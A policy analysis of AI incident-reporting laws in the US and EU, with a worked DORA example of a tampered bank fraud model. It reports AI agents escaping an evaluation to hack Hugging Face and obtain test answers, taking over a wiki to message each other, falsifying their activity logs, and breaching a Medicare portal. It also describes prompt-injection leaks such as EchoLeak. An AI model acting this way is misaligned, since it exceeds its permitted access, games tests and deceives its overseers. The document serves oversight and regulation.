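The laws also leave out models trained with less computing power. New York's law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a model below that threshold is exempt no matter how many power companies use it. All developers of covered models must report, but the state can seek penalties only from those with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

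California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. In New York, that period starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, California and New York give developers 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

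The reports can be very short. The New York State Legislature's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. California's form has the same four items, according to the text of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research service. A water regulator reading such a report would not learn which products contained the model.

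### Stolen weights and no injury

Under the state laws, a developer that discovers the theft of its model's weights apparently has no duty to report it if nobody has been hurt, even if hundreds of operators use the model. An unauthorised copy counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

A developer's lawyer would also have to consider the $1 billion test, since New York counts intangible property and the weights might be worth more than that. The theft would probably not meet the test, which requires the model itself to have acted, because a human stole the weights. It is also unclear what property the developer has lost, since it still has its own copy. The case for reporting would be stronger if the model had copied itself out while evading the developer's control.

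An earlier version of New York's bill, which San Francisco Public Press compared with California's law, was broader. It would have covered the theft or "escape" of a model if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even before any harm occurred.

The theft does not fit easily into any of the four harms listed in the EU's AI Act, but the Code of Practice treats it as a serious cybersecurity breach.

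| Rule | Report required for stolen weights? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, wording alone | Probably not, until one of the four harms follows | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | 5 days |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | Apparently not | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (federal bill) | Yes | 7 days |

Waiting for an injury before reporting the theft defeats the main purpose of the report. Banks and hospitals could use the time between the theft and the first attack to prepare. Under the state laws, they would probably hear nothing before the attack unless the developer volunteered the information.

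### The federal AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June, would require developers to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. The Secretary would first have to designate the models and developers covered, and would have to require faster reports where serious harm was imminent or continuing.

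The bill covers theft of model weights even if nobody is injured, and attempted theft if the developer reasonably thinks the thief had a credible prospect of success. It likewise covers signs, without any injury, that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to other systems.

It also treats some capabilities as reportable events, such as the ability to speed up weapons development or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability has no clear beginning or victim, and successive models may all have it to some degree. Without further guidance from the Secretary, a developer might have to report every new model, and the few reports of thefts would be mixed in with many general descriptions of what models can do.

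The bill's near-miss provision is more precise. A developer must report if serious harm was reasonably likely and was prevented only by something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards, such as luck or a third party's action. For example, a developer must report an attack on a power company if its filter fails and an engineer at the company happens to notice the attack, but not if the filter stops it. This provision closely resembles the AI Incident Database's test for a near harm.

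Nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against that developer in court, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. The developer would remain liable for the underlying event if someone proved it from other evidence. Failing to report could cost the developer up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

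LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) lists one sponsor, a Republican, and no action since the bill's referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte put forward in July, would create broader federal oversight of frontier AI.

If Congress passed the AI Incident Reporting Act, New York could let developers comply with a federal reporting rule instead of its own, provided the federal rule was at least substantially equivalent. The federal bill covers more events but allows developers seven days to report, compared with three in New York, so the state might refuse unless the Secretary set a shorter limit.

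### Two incidents in 2026

Two events at OpenAI have tested the existing laws. In the first, the intrusion mentioned earlier, models escaped from an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's systems. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the models were trying to get the answers to the test. In the second, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for about two months to exchange messages, leaving roughly 18,000 posts.

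| | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Event | July 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Discovery | Hugging Face detected the intrusion; OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May | Outside researchers found the posts |
| Public disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Press reports in early September; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| Report to the Commission | Yes, apparently by 31 July | Accounts conflict |

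When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, it did not know whose AI agent was responsible. OpenAI's announcement came five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Such a delay could matter a great deal to an operator in a critical sector, because its engineers cannot ask a developer to stop an agent if they do not know whose it is. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.

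The date OpenAI told the Commission about Hugging Face is less certain. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as telling reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of incidents "bilaterally before they become public". That could mean before OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, but the official gave no dates. In Anthropic's similar incident, a model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

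News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. According to TNW, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) stated on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Both outlets refer to the same Commission warning that incident reports are not a "tick-box" exercise, so one of them may have misunderstood which incident the warning concerned.

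The Commission has to judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". TNW cites a Reuters finding that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company said anything publicly. If the takeover counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code's five-day deadline had probably passed long before September. But nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm, and the Code sets no obvious deadline for an event without harm.

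Euractiv reports a third case, in which independent researchers said that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The company filed no formal report with the AI Office.

### Why California did not require a report

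California's emergency services office decided that the Hugging Face incident was not reportable. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. Mission Local found that the law did not cover the wiki either.

The first three parts of the definition clearly did not apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth part, on deception, came closer to applying. An independent investigation by the research organisation METR found that agents had falsified some of their own activity logs. The evaluation was meant to test hacking skills, so the exception for tests designed to elicit deception would arguably not apply. The state would still have had to find that the deception showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law gives no method for measuring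 that.

Fischer and Presta conclude that no escape so far has clearly met the threshold that the three state laws share. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would therefore have made no difference in these cases.

### Whether Article 55 covers models in testing

In the EU, the first point of dispute is whether Article 55 of the AI Act applied to the models. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that it probably did not. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market, and the reporting duty applies to providers of models already on the market. The evaluation was internal, and the model Küsters focuses on was unreleased.

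Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The Act also defines a "provider" as someone who places a model on the market. A company can therefore run a very capable model for months without having the legal status that triggers the duty.

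Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reach a different conclusion in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, arguing that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One possible difference is that OpenAI had already released one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, points out that this model was available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents involving it.

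If the duty applies only because the evaluation included a released model, it rests on a coincidence. Had OpenAI run the same evaluation with only unreleased models, the harm to Hugging Face could have been identical, but the duty would not have applied. This could easily happen, because companies test their most capable models before releasing them. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

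Andrš argues that even such a model may fall under the Act. Recital 97 gives some support for this. It says that the duties for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal uses that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that the duties might apply to an unreleased model that a developer relies on to build or run its commercial products. But recitals only help to interpret the Act, and this one does not mention testing.

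The duty seems to cover a released model even during an internal test, because Article 2(8) exempts only activity before release. For a model that a company has only tested, Küsters has the better reading of the text. An unreleased model that does real work inside the company falls between these cases, and a court could decide either way. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials, so applying it to an escape would be a stretch.

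Even if Article 55 applies, a developer must report the event only if it is a serious incident. Fischer and Presta observe that the Hugging Face attack arguably caused none of the four harms listed in the AI Act's definition. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The entry in the OECD's monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, classifies the event as a disruption of critical infrastructure. However, that label is AI-generated, and the AI Act covers only disruptions that are serious and irreversible.

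OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which lists cyberattacks among the breaches to report within five days and, according to act legal, applies throughout a model's life. OpenAI therefore had a reason to report under either reading of the Act. A developer that has not signed could rely on the narrower reading and not report. Both GovAI and Küsters want the rules to cover incidents during testing explicitly, and GovAI also wants them to cover training, internal use and near misses.

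### What the Commission has done since

The Commission has begun to act as though the Act applies. On 29 August, its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers. Huxiu describes this as the first confirmed use of the Commission's new enforcement powers over general-purpose models.

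Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. The requests concerned security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts still disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents.

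By late November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Its question about the number of incidents suggests that the incident reports filed until then had not given it a complete picture.

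The Commission had not announced a fine by early December. Several civil society groups and researchers, along with two members of the European Parliament, have asked EU leaders to make sure it uses all its powers, including evaluating models itself, imposing fines and removing models from the market. A formal decision would also give companies a clearer answer about models in testing than the Commission's non-binding guidance can.

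### Whether reports reach energy, health and finance authorities

No law described here guarantees that a developer's report will reach the authority for an affected sector. Each permits someone to pass it on.

| Law | First recipient | Route to a sector authority |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office | The developer also reports to national competent authorities "as appropriate" |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | That office or the attorney general may share it with the federal government or "appropriate" state agencies |
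| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The office may send it to other government bodies |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary may share it with other federal agencies |

In the AI Act, "national competent authorities" means the bodies that enforce the Act. In finance, this is often the existing supervisor, because the Act normally makes financial supervisors responsible for high-risk systems that banks and insurers use. An energy or water regulator has this role only if its government has assigned it one. The Act does not expressly require the AI Office to forward an Article 55 report to anyone else, so whether a grid regulator learns of an incident could depend on whether the developer considers it appropriate to report it to them.

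California allows incident reports to be passed on to other parts of government but does not require it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, which should make developers more willing to include detail but also means that a hospital cannot request one.

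In New York, AI developers' incident reports have a shorter route to financial regulators than to regulators of other critical sectors, perhaps by accident. A report about a stolen model would go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers in the state. The department's examiners might still not see a report about a model's internal use, because the office must restrict those reports to authorised staff. For hospitals and power companies, the office would have to contact another agency. The law requires it to consider severity, continuing risk and the need for coordination, but sets no deadline. From 2028 the office will also publish an annual summary with names removed, which could help regulators learn but would come too late to serve as a warning.

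The federal bill would bar authorities from using reports to regulate the developer, but they could still act on them in regulating other companies. A federal energy regulator, for example, could tell power companies to disconnect a compromised model. However, the bill's sharing clause does not mention state regulators, which supervise most American insurers and much of the electricity and water supply, and the bill takes its definition of "agency" from a law that covers only federal bodies.

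Developers also share information with each other. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes a voluntary agreement whose signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers vulnerabilities, unauthorised access to models and capabilities of concern, though details of how it works are unclear. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recognises in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that risks to critical infrastructure call for timely notice to "the right sets of actors". An agreement among developers cannot by itself ensure that a hospital regulator, for example, is notified.

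An incident in Australia shows how a developer's warning can be misdirected. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Each sector authority could reduce the risk of misdirected warnings with little effort by publishing an emergency contact for AI developers.

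Legislators could go further and require that urgent warnings be forwarded. A developer would keep a current list of the sectors known to use its models and name the affected ones in its first report. The recipient would then have to alert those sectors' authorities within, say, 24 hours. Developers that sell through other companies may not know every end user, so they would also have to warn those companies, which could check their own customer lists.

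The alert should be much shorter than the report, so that a leak would give attackers little to use. A health authority deciding whether to tell hospitals to switch to manual triage needs to know only which model and versions are affected, the dates, the likely effect on users and what users should do.

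## A worked example: a manipulated fraud-detection model at a bank

This case is invented. At 08:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, monitoring software at an EU bank shows a sharp rise in declined card payments. The bank's fraud-scoring model, which an outside supplier maintains, has begun to rate ordinary purchases as fraud. At 13:00, staff end five hours of blocked payments by switching back to the previous version of the model, and they classify the event as a major incident.

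By then the model has affected 150,000 of the bank's 1.2 million card clients. It has declined 180,000 payments, and the service handles a million payments on an average day. The bank estimates its losses at €240,000. On Wednesday the supplier discovers that an intruder had tampered with its latest update.

### Whether the incident is major

Under DORA, the EU's resilience law for finance, the bank must report the incident if it is "major". *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* classifies an incident as major if it has affected critical services and either involves a successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses or meets at least two of six thresholds.

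An incident affects critical services if it affects systems that support an important function, affects a financial service that requires authorisation, or gives an intruder access to the firm's systems. A trade association asked whether all three had to apply, warning that the second alone would make almost every incident at a regulated firm major. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and its two sister authorities answered that any one is enough. The warning seems exaggerated, because an incident must also pass the second part of the test to count as major. Card payments are an authorised service, so the bank's incident clearly affects critical services.

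| Criterion | Threshold | The bank's figures | Met on Monday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients, financial counterparties and transactions | More than 10% of the service's clients or 100,000 clients; more than 30% of counterparties; or more than 10% of the daily average number or value of transactions | 150,000 ÷ 1,200,000 = 12.5% of clients; 180,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 18% of payments | Yes |
| Reputational impact | Media coverage, repeated complaints from different clients, likely failure to meet regulatory requirements, or likely loss of clients with a material effect | Complaints all morning | Yes |
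| Duration and downtime | Longer than 24 hours, or more than 2 hours of downtime in systems behind an important function | 5 hours of partial blocking | Probably |
| Geographical spread | Impact in at least two member states | Staff have not checked where the clients live | Unclear |
| Data losses | Damage to data that harms the firm's business objectives or compliance, or a malicious intrusion that may lead to data losses | Nobody yet knows about the tampering | Unclear |
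| Economic impact | Costs and losses above €100,000, or likely to exceed it | €240,000 | Yes |

The incident is major because the client and economic thresholds together are enough to classify it as such. For a bank with 1.2 million clients, the limit of 100,000 clients is lower than the 10% limit, which would be 120,000. For banks with fewer than a million clients, the 10% limit is lower, so a bank with 50,000 card clients passes the client threshold once an incident affects more than 5,000 of them.

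Partial blocking should count as downtime, although the bank could argue that it had none because the card system stayed online and the model answered every request. The Commission's regulation measures downtime from the moment a service is "fully or partially unavailable" to clients or other users, and the service was unavailable to any client whose card the model declined.

The data-loss criterion is harder to apply, even after the supplier discovers the tampering. Under the regulation, data loss includes damage to the trustworthiness of a data source and unauthorised changes that make data inaccurate. An altered model from a trusted supplier seems to fit both, if a model counts as data. It is debatable whether there was also an intrusion into the bank's systems, since the attacker broke into the supplier's network and the bank installed the altered file itself. The answer doesn't change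 the classification here, but it could for a smaller attack. If the altered file gave the attacker a way into the bank's systems and put data at risk, the incident would be major even if it affected only one client.

### When each report is due

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines. Suppose the bank sends its first notice at 16:00 on Monday and its intermediate report exactly when it is due.

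| Report | Rule | Due |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | 4 hours after classification, and no later than 24 hours after the bank becomes aware | Monday 11 January, 17:00 |
| Intermediate report | 72 hours after the bank submits the first notice | Thursday 14 January, 16:00 |
| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | Sunday 14 February, or by noon on Monday 15 February |

The 24-hour limit, which would expire at 08:00 on Tuesday, makes no difference here. It matters only if a firm classifies the incident between 20 and 24 hours after becoming aware of it. If it classifies the incident earlier, the four-hour limit expires first. After 24 hours, the regulation gives the firm four hours from classification, so a bank that classified this incident at 09:00 on Tuesday could report at 13:00, although a supervisor would want to know why it took 25 hours to classify an incident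 with 150,000 blocked clients.

Filing an hour early also moves the deadline for the bank's intermediate report an hour earlier. The bank must submit that report even if nothing has changed. If it later updates the report, the month allowed for the final report starts again.

When a deadline falls on a weekend or bank holiday, financial firms can generally report by noon on the next working day, but banks get this extension only for the final report. If the model had failed on a Saturday, the bank would have had to report that weekend, while a small payment company might have been able to wait until Monday.

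The bank sends its reports only to its national supervisor. FMA's *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial supervisor, explains that the supervisor forwards them to the relevant EU financial authority and, where applicable, to the European Central Bank and the national cybersecurity authority. The bank must also tell its clients about the incident and what it is doing to limit the damage, because the incident affected their financial interests.

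### Whether the AI Act requires another report

Article 73 of the AI Act does not apply to this incident, because the high-risk rules it depends on do not start until December 2027.

The answer would probably be the same after that date. Annex III of the Act classes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. No other entry in the annex seems to fit a model that screens card payments. The supplier, which is the provider under the Act, would therefore have no duty under Article 73 to report the tampering, however many banks used its model.

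The exception depends on what the system is for. If the supplier also sold the scores for deciding who gets a loan, that use could make the system high-risk. Article 73 would then require a report only if the incident caused one of the Act's four harms, and a morning of declined payments would probably not count as one.

### The first notice

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/302* (2025) provides one template for all three reports. The template has 76 fields. Of these, 25 belong to the first notice, including 15 for general details such as names and contacts. Times are in UTC, so a bank in central Europe enters 08:00 in January as 07:00. The bank's first notice, without most of the general details, might read as follows.

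| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of submission | Initial notification |
| Bank's reference | CARD-2027-01 |
| Detected | 11 January 2027, 07:00 UTC |
| Classified as major | 11 January 2027, 12:00 UTC |
| Description | From 07:00 UTC the bank's fraud-scoring model wrongly declined card payments after a supplier's update. This affected about 150,000 clients (estimate). The bank restored the previous version at 12:00 UTC and payments are back to normal. The cause of the fault is unknown. The bank cannot rule out tampering. |
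| Criteria that made the incident major | Critical services; clients and transactions; reputational impact; duration and downtime; economic impact |
| Member states affected | Blank until the bank has checked clients' addresses |
| How the bank discovered it | Monitoring systems |
| Origin | Third-party provider (supplier's name and identification code) |
| Business continuity plan activated | Yes |
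| Other relevant information | The incident involves an AI model, version 7.2, which the bank installed on 10 January at 21:00 UTC. The bank has saved the model's inputs, scores and logs. Other banks may use the same version. |

The last entry contains what other banks most need to know, but the bank included much of it voluntarily. The template has no field for whether an AI system was involved. The bank could truthfully have reported "a faulty software update", and the supervisor might never have learned that someone had manipulated a model. Under the template, banks report software versions where available, but only in the intermediate report.

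### What changes in the later reports

The later reports repeat the first notice with corrections and additions. The bank knows about the tampering by Thursday and how it happened by February. The table uses local time.

| Matter | First notice | Intermediate report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Detected on Monday at 08:00 | The altered update arrived on Sunday at 22:00 | No change |
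| Length | Five hours of blocking | Downtime of 5 hours; duration of 2 days and 20 hours, until staff removed the last altered file | No change |
| Attacker | Not ruled out | Supply-chain attack | The intruder used a supplier employee's stolen password |
| Countries | Blank | 3,000 of the affected clients live in a neighbouring member state | No change |
| Criteria | Five | Adds geographical spread and data losses | No change |
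| Cause | Unknown fault after an update | Tampering at the supplier | Tampering, and the bank's failure to test the update before using it |
| Response | Previous version restored | All updates from the supplier suspended | The bank runs each update on past payments before it goes live |
| Cost | Likely to exceed €100,000 | No figure due yet | €240,000 |

The bank must measure the incident's duration from when it began, if its logs show this, until staff resolved it. With the new start time, the duration is 68 hours. This meets the duration threshold, so the bank no longer has to decide whether partial blocking counts as downtime.

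In the final report, the bank also has to choose from the template's list of causes. The options under "malicious actions" are deliberate internal actions; physical damage, manipulation or theft; and fraudulent actions. None clearly describes an outsider who alters a supplier's software, and this part of the list has no "other". The bank would probably choose the option that mentions manipulation, add "third-party failures" and insufficient software testing, and explain the attack in the free-text field.

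Suppose the bank's drafts contain two mistakes that a supervisor should spot. The first is in the intermediate report, where the bank selects only "cybersecurity-related" as the type of incident. The template allows several answers, and this incident was also payment-related and, because it began at a third party, an external event. A supervisor who searched for payment failures would miss the report. In their *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), the European Supervisory Authorities suspect that firms under-report payment-related incidents in this way.

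The second mistake is in the final report, where the bank gives its costs as €205,000. That covers €95,000 in compensation to clients, €60,000 in lost fees and €50,000 for outside investigators, but leaves out €35,000 of staff time. Another joint answer on the EBA's website confirms that working time clearly spent on an incident counts, even if the bank pays no overtime. The omission doesn't affect the classification here, since €205,000 already exceeds the €100,000 threshold. But if the other costs had come to only €80,000, leaving out staff time would have put the reported total below the threshold, which could change the classification of an incident that met only one other threshold.

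This mistake may be common. In almost 40% of the major incidents in the European Supervisory Authorities' report, firms reported no costs, which is hard to believe if staff had to deal with the incidents. The bank must also report gross costs, without subtracting money it recovers from the supplier. Recovered money goes in a separate field, where some firms entered dates instead of amounts.

### With 40,000 clients and no attacker

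Now suppose the supplier made an honest mistake and the faulty update blocked payments for 40,000 clients, again for five hours. If the other figures fall in proportion, the model declined 48,000 payments and the bank lost €64,000.

The incident can fall under DORA even without an attacker. Supervisors do not limit the law's definition of an incident to attacks, although its reference to events that compromise "the security of the network and information systems" could suggest that limit. Firms classed 51% of the major incidents in 2025 as system failures and 10% as cybersecurity-related. The FMA notes that banks must also report operational incidents that affect payments, whether or not an attack caused them.

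But the bank can no longer rely on the criteria that made the first case easy. The incident affected 3.3% of clients and 4.8% of daily payments, and losses are below €100,000. Nobody altered data without permission, so the data-loss criterion is probably not met. The incident lasted 15 hours from the arrival of the update, which is below the duration threshold.

The remaining criteria are downtime, complaints and geographical spread, and any two of them are enough. Clients will almost certainly complain, and partial blocking should count as downtime, so the incident is probably still major. A bank with only domestic clients that read "downtime" as a complete outage would conclude that the incident is not major and not report it. A bank that is unsure can report the incident and later reclassify it as non-major if it never met the test.

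A second faulty update could also change the answer, because incidents count together if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent cause and jointly meet the test. Two incidents of this size would together cost €128,000, which meets the economic threshold, and the complaints would meet the second criterion. Most financial firms must check for such repeats every month.

There is no similar rule for adding up incidents across firms. If the same update blocked 40,000 clients at each of six banks, it would affect 240,000 people, but each bank would apply the thresholds to its own figures. DORA allows a supplier to file one report for several firms in the same country, but only if the firms have outsourced their reporting to it, their supervisor permits it, and each firm has already classified the incident as major. If each of the six banks decided not to report, the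 supervisor would not know about the fault they shared.

### The same fault at an electricity distributor

Suppose instead that the intruder tampers with an update to an AI load-control system, which decides whose supply to cut when a local network is overloaded. The system wrongly disconnects 150,000 of an electricity distributor's 1.2 million customers for five hours, and the distributor loses €240,000. The timing is the same as at the bank.

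The distributor reports under its country's version of NIS2 rather than DORA, which does not cover it. Unless the national authority has set numerical thresholds, the distributor must judge whether the disruption was "severe". Cutting off 150,000 homes would surely count as severe.

| | Bank, under DORA | Distributor, under NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A critical service and numerical thresholds | Mainly severe disruption or considerable damage, with any national thresholds |
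| First report | Monday, 17:00 | Tuesday, 08:00 |
| Second report | Thursday, 16:00 | Thursday, 08:00 |
| Final report | One month after the latest intermediate report | One month after the second report |

The bank therefore has to report its declined payments 15 hours sooner than the distributor has to report a power cut. A distributor that matters for cross-border electricity flows may have less time, because a separate EU network code sets a four-hour limit for serious cyberattacks.

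The AI Act also treats the two systems differently. A load-control system could be a high-risk safety component, so from December 2027 its supplier might have to report deaths or serious injuries under Article 73. The supplier would not have to report the power cut itself, because it was reversible.

The power cut could also lead banks to file reports. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, banks' data centres kept running on backup generators, but many branches closed and card terminals ran out of battery or lost their connection. According to the European Supervisory Authorities, the blackout contributed to a visible peak in DORA reports that month. Financial supervisors could receive dozens of reports about the effects of a failed load-control system, while the cause could appear only in the report to the energy authority.

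DORA's thresholds would work badly for electricity. If the faulty system disconnected 40,000 homes for five hours, the distributor would be far below both client limits, as the bank was. But the outage would total 200,000 household-hours, twenty times the threshold suggested earlier for a water regulator. When a card fails, the customer can often pay in cash or come back later, but a power cut may endanger someone who depends on a ventilator at home within hours.

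The structure of DORA's test would transfer to other sectors better than its specific thresholds. An energy regulator could require reports when an incident affects an essential service and meets any two of several thresholds, with separate rules for intrusions and repeated faults. It would need to replace declined payments and lost fees with measures such as household-hours without power and the number of disconnected customers who rely on medical equipment. It could also add up the effects of a shared fault across distributors, which DORA does not do for banks.

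## What authorities do with reports and what existing schemes have shown

In the bank example, the first notice reaches the supervisor at 16:00 on Monday. The bank's payments are working again by then, but other banks may have installed the same update on Sunday night. Unless the supervisor acts within hours, each of them will have to discover the fault for itself.

### From report to warning

An authority's work on a report has five steps, and each needs different people.

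| Step | What the authority does in the bank's case | Skills it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Notices that other banks may run version 7.2 and marks the notice urgent | Knowledge of payments and of how models fail |
| Help | Puts the bank in touch with a CSIRT that can examine the update | Incident responders, and an engineer who can compare two versions of a model |
| Warning | Gets the supplier's customer list and tells those banks to check their version | Clear writing, current contact details, permission to send a warning without a long approval process |
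| Investigation | Finds out how the intruder altered the update and why the bank did not test it | Forensic specialists, machine-learning engineers, lawyers |
| Sector-wide lessons | Looks for similar failures elsewhere and changes its guidance or inspections | Statisticians, inspectors, people who write rules |

Triage means separating real incidents from false alarms and deciding which to handle first. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no standard classification for this, so two authorities may rank the same event differently. An authority should consider who else could be affected as well as the current harm. If it ranked reports only by current harm, it would give the bank's notice low priority because the harm is over.

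Authorities need someone on duty at night, and covering one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week. That is about 4.5 people working 37.5 hours each, or five or six once holidays and training are included. A small water regulator can't afford that for a few dozen reports a year, so it would do better to share a CSIRT's duty desk and keep its own engineers on call.

CSIRTs are good at removing intruders but have less experience with models that fail when no intruder is involved. Few sector authorities could employ enough machine-learning engineers to fill that gap. A central AI body could lend them engineers, which would be another reason to have one.

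The hardest decision is when to warn others. On Monday afternoon nobody knows why the bank's model failed. If checking the version and switching back costs another bank €2,000 in staff time, and a morning of blocked payments costs €240,000, a warning is worthwhile when the chance that the other bank has the same fault exceeds

2,000 ÷ 240,000, or about 1 in 120.

The supervisor should therefore send the warning at once and state that the cause is unknown. The answer could be different for a hospital, where switching off a triage tool has its own risks. This calculation also leaves out the harm from frequent false alarms, which make people stop reading warnings.

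In the US, CIRCIA will require CISA to pass reports to the relevant federal agencies within 24 hours and to publish anonymised findings every quarter.

The AI Act is weaker on early warning. The European Commission's draft guidance lists it as an aim of Article 73, but the article does not require an authority to warn other users of a faulty system. The authority has seven days after a report to take appropriate measures and must tell the Commission about the incident immediately. If a provider takes the full 15 days to report, 22 days could pass before the authority acts. The draft describes the Commission's own role only in a one-line note about an alert system for other authorities, which is too little detail to judge the system.

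### What investigators of AI agents need

An investigator can often reproduce an ordinary software fault by running the program again, but an AI agent may behave differently the second time, and the web page or email that misled it may be gone.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to identify three kinds of cause in AI agent incidents. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted, though the term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

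Three causes could together explain why the hospital agent sent out patient records after reading hidden instructions in an email. Its filter missed the malicious text, the hospital had given it access to every patient's file, and it treated part of an email as an order. The developer can improve the filter, but only the hospital can restrict the access. If investigators identified only "prompt injection" as the cause, their findings might lead to just one of those fixes.

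Investigators need three kinds of information to test such explanations. Ezell and colleagues say that some of it should be in the report and that companies should keep the rest in case an investigator asks for it.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts | Full inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and anonymised user identifiers |
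| System | Exact version, public documentation, settings that are not sensitive | Training and test records, a log of changes, secure access to the same version |
| Tools | Name, version and what each tool lets the agent do | What the agent did with each tool, how it got access, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Outsiders could tell from public information that the safeguards had failed, but not whether the model had misclassified the hidden text as a user's request or had identified it as malicious and complied anyway. These faults need different fixes, and only the logs could show which one had occurred.

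A model's written reasoning can help answer such questions, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect how the model reached its output. An investigator should check the reasoning against what the agent did.

Companies may delete evidence of an incident before anyone asks for it. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Some business customers had agreements with Anthropic or OpenAI that the developer would store nothing. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping full logs for an initial period, and for longer where an incident is more likely or could be more severe, which would include most uses in critical sectors.

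The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what reports on attacked agents should contain. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, their paper, warns that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up slowly. If an attacker plants a false entry in an agent's memory in January and uses it in September, a company that deletes logs after six months will no longer have the record of the first step. A log of changes to the agent's memory takes up far less space than a full record of its activity, so a company could keep it for several years.

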